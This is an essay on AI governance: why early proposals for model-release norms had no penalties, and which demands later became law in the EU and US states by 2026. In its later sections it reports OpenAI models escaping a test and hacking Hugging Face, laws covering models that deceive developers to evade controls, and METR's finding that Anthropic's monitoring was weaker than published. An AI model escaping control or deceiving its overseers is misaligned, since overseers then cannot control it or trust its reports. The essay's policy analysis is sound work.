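A majority vote would nearly eliminate the problem, because at least three of the five developers would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1%. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence before deciding, which the Stanford board would have encouraged. Developers who cannot consult one another could still account for the curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each member of a group of four should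 act only if the estimate exceeds the typical size of an error.

A vote on whether to release a model works only if the losing side accepts the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of five countries, one of which wants to vote on a plan to cool the climate but will carry it out whatever the result. EleutherAI was in a similar position on models of GPT-3's size, because it had already concluded that publishing them did more good than harm. It was almost certain to release them, so it made little difference how many other developers were cautious.

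Developers also do not decide independently, as the release of GPT-2 showed. AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it withheld its own similar model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Such deference makes a release less likely than the formula predicts. Other groups published because similar models were already available. One release therefore made the next more likely, although each later release probably added less harm. Developers who read the same papers may make the same mistakes. If all five always erred together, the chance of a release would stay at 10%.

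Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one member who underestimates a good plan can block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A release rule that needed every large developer's agreement would have been just as easy to block.

Dissenters are also sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted online in reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues argue that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. Scientists today win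 prizes for originality, so they may need less encouragement to act alone.

### What researchers said about withholding models

The curse applies only if the release is harmful, which many AI researchers doubted. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, including university researchers, employees of company laboratories and staff of the Partnership on AI. Shevlane met some at conferences and contacted others through bulk emails, which most recipients ignored. Those who replied were probably more interested in risk than their colleagues, so the interviews show which arguments researchers made but not how common each was.

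Some people regarded a trained model as scientific knowledge, which they thought was good for the world on balance. The most senior researcher at one large company laboratory could not think of a model that would do more harm than good. Shevlane objected that a model is at least partly a machine, because researchers often have little idea how their models work, yet other people can put them to practical use.

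Others accepted that people might misuse models but thought governments should deal with it. One doctoral student said of the person who builds a system, "I'm not sure it's your responsibility". Another expected their own work to be "pretty harmful" but continued because they thought someone else would do it otherwise. In the two-developer example, this student is like a developer who assumes the other will skip review and concludes that being the only one to do it would achieve nothing.

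A third group thought secrecy was the greater danger. Grover was a model built to write and detect fake news, and its lead author told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it." He believed researchers needed such models to develop defences. His team gave the largest version of the model to researchers who asked by email, after he looked up their names online.

These sincere disagreements help explain why nobody could write a common rule on open release, but not why the rules people did agree on had no penalties. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs agreed that providers should test their models and document weaknesses, yet they left each company to judge its own compliance.

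Persuasion sometimes changed a decision to release a model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. OpenAI's head of policy described how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still intended to go ahead. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself probably mattered little, but that AI developers needed to get used to allowing one another time for caution before they built something dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private. It later proved much weaker than he had thought.

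Two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 that August. They had emailed some of the model's creators for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff about the release. An informal norm could work only if everyone able to replicate a model was persuaded before releasing it, and someone persuaded once might still decide differently about a later model. Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2, but a year later he co-founded EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3 in the open.

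### No agreed measure of risk

A rule against releasing dangerous models needs some way to identify them. Askell and colleagues thought that even technical experts might find a system's risks extremely difficult to measure, and that regulators without good information could be too strict or too lenient.

It was also hard to say which paper crossed a line, because a typical paper improves only slightly on the last one. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, one researcher joked on Twitter that the model had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points and added, "So it's dangerous now." A Partnership on AI employee told Shevlane that they had no good answer to this. A laboratory that called its own model unusually dangerous also seemed to be boasting, because the novelty that made a model risky would earn scientific credit.

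Reviewers therefore tended to focus on risks they could do something about. Shevlane asked a few researchers how much AI research could be even remotely relevant to surveillance. One said probably all of it, and another said more than half. A conference could not reject half its papers, so NeurIPS could influence only how authors wrote about surveillance. Shevlane suggests that a crude rule, such as delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year, might fit the way risk builds up better than judging each paper separately would.

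Uncertainty better explains why the proposals were vague than why they were not binding. The biologists at Asilomar were largely guessing too, yet the National Institutes of Health soon required its grantees to follow rules based on their approach. An AI funder or regulator could likewise have required every large developer to complete a review without specifying in advance which results were unacceptable.

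### Conveners had little that developers needed

NIH could withhold money that biologists needed, but the groups that convened AI developers had much less to withhold. A Partnership on AI employee spoke to Shevlane mainly about the organisation's lack of power over researchers, and did not want it to take a strong position before researchers had been "brought along". Another interviewee said that leverage in the field came from "being attached to a big computer".

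Salesforce, a business software company, spoke to Partnership staff before releasing a language model in September 2019. The model was slightly larger than the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. Salesforce published it anyway, asking people not to use it to promote violence or hatred, and acknowledged that this request had no legal force. The Partnership had no means of delaying the release.

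Researchers wanted NeurIPS to accept their papers, but the conference could not easily use this as leverage. Shevlane found that people regarded rejection on ethical grounds as very harsh, and that organisers lacked the authority to reject many papers for their risks. Organisers mostly asked for revisions instead.

Employers had more control, because company laboratories often check papers before publication and a manager can refuse permission. One doctoral student imagined a company telling a researcher, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". University departments rarely have this power over their staff. A company can enforce its own policy on its researchers quite effectively, but the policy does not bind the company itself.

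Several companies held back models in 2019 and early 2020, although no rule required it. Google withheld a chatbot, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters. Facebook did not publish a poker-playing program that people could have used to cheat online. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia had withheld a model to avoid bad publicity after the debate over GPT-2. This evidence about Nvidia's motives is second-hand, but it suggests that fear of criticism can sometimes act as a penalty greater than 1. The penalty is unreliable because its size depends on how much attention a release attracts and how much the developer cares about criticism.

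Suppliers of computing power could perhaps have imposed a more reliable one. Askell and colleagues suggested rewarding responsible developers with early access to the latest hardware. In 2019 Google's cloud business instead gave free computing to people copying GPT-2. Leahy estimated that he had used about $43,000 worth, and the Brown students used about $500,000 worth, though they said they had wasted most of it. Google, the supplier with the most leverage, had a commercial reason to help people get around OpenAI's restrictions. One of the students explained that it wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its chips. After the attention Leahy had received, Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly.

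This lack of leverage is the explanation that best fits the table. No convener controlled anything a large developer needed to release a model. By contrast, authors added impact statements when NeurIPS required them, and Hugging Face could disable Kilcher's model, because each organisation controlled something the other party wanted to use.

### The race after ChatGPT and the fear of antitrust law

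OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after all the proposals had appeared. The commercial race that followed may explain why developers did not add penalties later, but it cannot explain why the proposals began without them. Suppose the race raises a developer's gain from skipping the review alone from 4 to 6, while each developer still gains 3 if both review. The penalty needed to make reviewing the better choice when the rival reviews then rises from more than 1 to more than 3.

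The pressure remained in July 2026, when senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the statement later became evidence in an antitrust case against the signatories' employers.

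Antitrust law forbids competitors from making certain agreements that harm customers, such as fixing prices. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

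The plaintiffs object to private agreements among competitors. According to Huamani, they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. In the two-developer example, they would allow A to review alone, to its own disadvantage, or the government to impose the penalty, but not A and B to agree between themselves.

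The suit contains only allegations and came more than four years after the last of the proposals, so it is weak evidence that fear of antitrust law held back developers in 2022. Publishing usage rules or sharing lessons about misuse also restricts competition much less than an agreed slowdown would. But companies that wanted to punish one another for releasing a model too soon would have had to consider antitrust law, and Askell and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that joint work on safety must comply with it. Amodei also acknowledged the problem in his essay and asked the US government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Antitrust law was not an obstacle to a conference, funder or government acting alone, so it explains only why companies did not bind one another.

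### The case for starting without force

Not every proposal was an attempt at regulation. Liang and colleagues wanted to start with a small board and learn from particular cases. A board with a veto would have had to decide immediately who its members were, which models it covered and what counted as safe, and nobody had good answers to those questions.

An early rule might also have been wrong. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because it feared the model would be used to produce large amounts of machine-written text, but by November 2019 it had found no strong evidence of this. If a regulator had banned the release of models with more than a billion parameters in February 2019, the ban would soon have covered ordinary research tools. Askell and colleagues warned that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and increase risk, and that AI companies can move to another country to escape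 it.

Some practices spread without a penalty for ignoring them. Conferences copied the NeurIPS checklist, and policies restricting use became common among developers. Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success because it delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. In March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner for researchers and managers on the malicious use of research. The guests disagreed on whether companies should check papers for such uses, but one senior manager left wanting to consider adding a check to a large laboratory's review process.

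These practices were mostly cheap or useful to the organisations that adopted them. A usage policy protects a company from spammers, and a short delay costs little if the developer has no product to sell. Their adoption is therefore weaker evidence that developers would voluntarily accept an expensive review or give up a profitable launch.

### How well companies kept voluntary promises

Later promises to governments are a better test. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements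 in discussion with colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had also had the least time. Companies did well on some items and badly on others:

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
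| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which also helps sell the models. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost money or gave outsiders more information. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-developer example when nobody imposes a penalty.

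The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A company with good security may score low because it keeps the details secret. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, so a low score on the others may mean that a company didn't publish what it did, rather than that it broke its promise. Some high scores are also too generous. The average for labelling machine-made images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks.

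Nobody had scored the companies before they made the promises, so the scores also cannot show what the promises changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. The White House created no system to monitor compliance and no penalty for failure, and some promises were so vague that careful readers could disagree about whether a company had kept them.

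At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. The White House scores do not cover these commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published advice on putting such frameworks into practice. Its six members had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The group's advice may have helped, or the group may have attracted the companies that were already doing the most.

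The researchers recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove that it did so. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, including what it changed because of the commitment. Without such a report, outsiders cannot tell a company that keeps its promises privately from one that ignores them.

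## Which of the proposals' demands later became law

By December 2026, laws required the largest AI developers to document certain risks of their models and to report serious incidents to a government. Most of the other demands in the 2020–2022 proposals still depended on voluntary agreements or, in the United States, on pressure from the federal government.

Four laws impose most of these duties. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which are roughly what the Stanford group called foundation models. Three American states regulate "frontier" models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

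| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | State in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force | $1 million per violation |
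| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | The same | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York first set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but cut them when it brought its law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

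These thresholds would have excluded every model debated in 2022. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and Google's much larger PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24. Only the EU's basic duties, which don't have such a high threshold, would have applied to them.

In SB 53, California's legislature does not credit the proposals of 2020–2022. It cites a policy working group and notes that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces the law's approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and says that SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Rishi Bommasani helped write Stanford's review board proposal and was a lead writer of the California report, but his role in both is not evidence that the proposal led to the law.

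### Documentation of risks

NeurIPS, the Partnership on AI and the three companies that sold language models all wanted developers to write down how their work could do harm. Legislators have adopted this demand more fully than any of the others.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's requirements are nearly identical, though a developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

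Both states define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company can therefore comply without mentioning bias, privacy or jobs, which were common subjects of the NeurIPS statements.

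California and New York also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form. This resembles the marginal-risk test that Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2023. But the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too.

In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give information about their models to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks found. The AI Office can demand these records, and incomplete or misleading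 answers can lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* European officials can therefore get more information than is published in California, but the public sees less of it.

A large developer in California or New York can also be fined for breaking its own published framework, which makes some voluntary promises binding. If a company commits in its framework to two weeks of outside testing before every launch and then launches a model after three days of testing, the attorney general can sue. But the company can first change the framework to require only three days. It would then have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the launch would probably be lawful.

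The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and a profitable launch could easily be worth more. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. California and New York require smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports, but the main penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers.

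### Review before release

None of the four laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. California and New York require large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The reviewers can all be the developer's own employees, and the state does not receive a draft of the description to approve.

New York comes closest to a licence on paper. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what its models can do, and the law gives the regulator no power to refuse a complete statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York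 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration and created an enforcement unit in the attorney general's office.

The EU has more power, but mostly after release. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now obtain access to a model, evaluate it and order the provider to reduce its risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Article 93 also lets the Commission stop distribution by restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it, which no state law in the table allows.

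### Federal review in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks under the order. They also design a framework that lets developers ask whether an unreleased model is covered and then give the government access to it up to 30 days before release.

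The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The government had barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the Brennan Center (2026) reported, and export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Export law is poorly suited to this use, according to an essay from the Harvard Law Review. The government could have tried to put the models in a listed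 category of controlled goods, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that created a category for model weights.

OpenAI changed its plans without such an order. On June 26 it confirmed that government pressure had led it to limit GPT-5.6 at first to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats these events as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary in name only. The argument is persuasive about the framework's effect, because a company that has seen a competitor's best models go offline for almost three weeks has a strong reason to accept a request for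 review, even if the order makes review voluntary.

An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the action against Anthropic followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and that outsiders could not tell whether safety or hostility to the company had motivated it. Unlike most of the 2020–2022 proposals, which had published rules and no penalty, federal review has a severe penalty and rules that developers' critics and customers cannot read.

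Opponents of licensing want to keep review voluntary. The James Madison Institute warns that future administrations could use compulsory review for political ends. It prefers the existing tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. Those tests need no new law, but developers can decline them.

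### An outside reviewer

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside auditor. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent party every year to check its compliance with the law. The developer must send the report to the state and publish a redacted copy within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Failing to have the audit can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

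An Illinois auditor will judge whether the developer followed the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor also has no power to delay a release. Qualified auditors may be hard to find, and Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not exist yet. In New York, a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

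California and New York require large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators were involved with each model. A company that used none for a model could apparently comply by saying so, unless its own framework had promised to use them.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but can try to show compliance in another way.

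In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, companies also voluntarily committed to outside checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

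Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or the US government. The call created no legal penalty, so it resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024.

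In one such check, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked.

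Examples withheld from the public report also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a strong case for giving reviewers confidential material, though the public has to trust METR's description of what it contains.

The review could not establish that the models were safe. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. An evaluator's independence does not help if it cannot detect the danger. METR had no power to make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay its next model. Its conclusion would also become less reassuring as the models grew more capable.

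### Staged access

No law in the table requires a developer to release a model in stages. California and New York require transparency reports to state general restrictions on a model's use only if the developer has set any.

The EU's Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. Signatories may choose other safeguards if they reduce the risk enough, so the Code does not require staged access.

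The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government securing staged access. Unlike in the staged release that Liang and colleagues described in 2022, federal officials vetted the first recipients. Nobody published a standard that the model had to meet before wider release, so the next developer cannot prepare to meet one.

### Access for independent researchers

Stanford's main demand, wider access for researchers, has mostly not become law. California, New York and Illinois do not require any developer to let academics study a model. All three exempt a developer from publishing a transparency report when it shares a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also exempts access given mainly for research. These exemptions remove some paperwork for a developer willing to share a model, but they do not help a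 researcher who is refused access.

The Code of Practice again goes further. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing or for publishing what they find. Because this access is meant for monitoring systemic risks after release, a researcher studying how a model memorises home addresses, or whether it works well in Kiswahili, may not qualify. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but these experts work for the regulator on questions it chooses.

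SB 53 might help researchers get computing power. It provides for a group of 14 people from universities, labour organisations and elsewhere to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. Even a completed cluster would not give researchers companies' private model weights.

### Lessons about incidents

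The three companies and the Stanford group wanted developers to share what they learned about faults and misuse. Governments now require some reporting, but the reports go to officials.

| Where | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
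| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In the three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to the state's maximum.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident proved too narrow in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the law, an incident that injures nobody generally counts only if it causes over $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reported that the law did not cover the hack, and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener,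 considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better incident reporting among the improvements the state needed.

Ordinary misuse fits the definition even less. OpenAI would not have had to report its 2022 discovery that people were using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products.

California and New York keep individual reports out of public records. Officials will publish anonymous totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Confidentiality may make companies more candid and keep details from attackers, but another developer could wait months to hear about a fault and still not learn which model had it. Officials may pass reports to other agencies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*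 (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a platform that state financial regulators already have. The signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents. This is closer to what the Stanford group wanted, but a company that stays silent faces no penalty.

### How the rules treat open weights

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not exempt open releases. Both define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer must publish its transparency report by the time it posts the weights. The requirement to describe how weights are secured applies only to unreleased weights. The revenue threshold probably matters more to groups like EleutherAI, whose annual revenue is far below $500 million and which would be exempt from the heavier duties even if they trained a frontier model.

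The EU exempts open models from some of the duties it places on closed ones, unless they pose systemic risk. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, but the provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A licence for non-commercial research only, like Meta's for OPT-175B, would not qualify, because users must be free to use, modify and distribute the model. BLOOM would be a harder case, since its licence allowed all three but forbade 13 uses.

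People who adapt open models mostly fall outside these rules. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and a person fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few processors will not reach it. The Commission's guidelines generally make someone who modifies a model responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and Yannic Kilcher's fine-tuning of GPT-J would have fallen far below that.

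The power to withdraw a model also depends on how the developer released it. Anthropic could take its models offline in June because they ran on computers it controlled or could cut off. A recall order from the Commission would not remove the copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. A government would have to act before release to be effective, and none of the four laws lets it review a model at that point.
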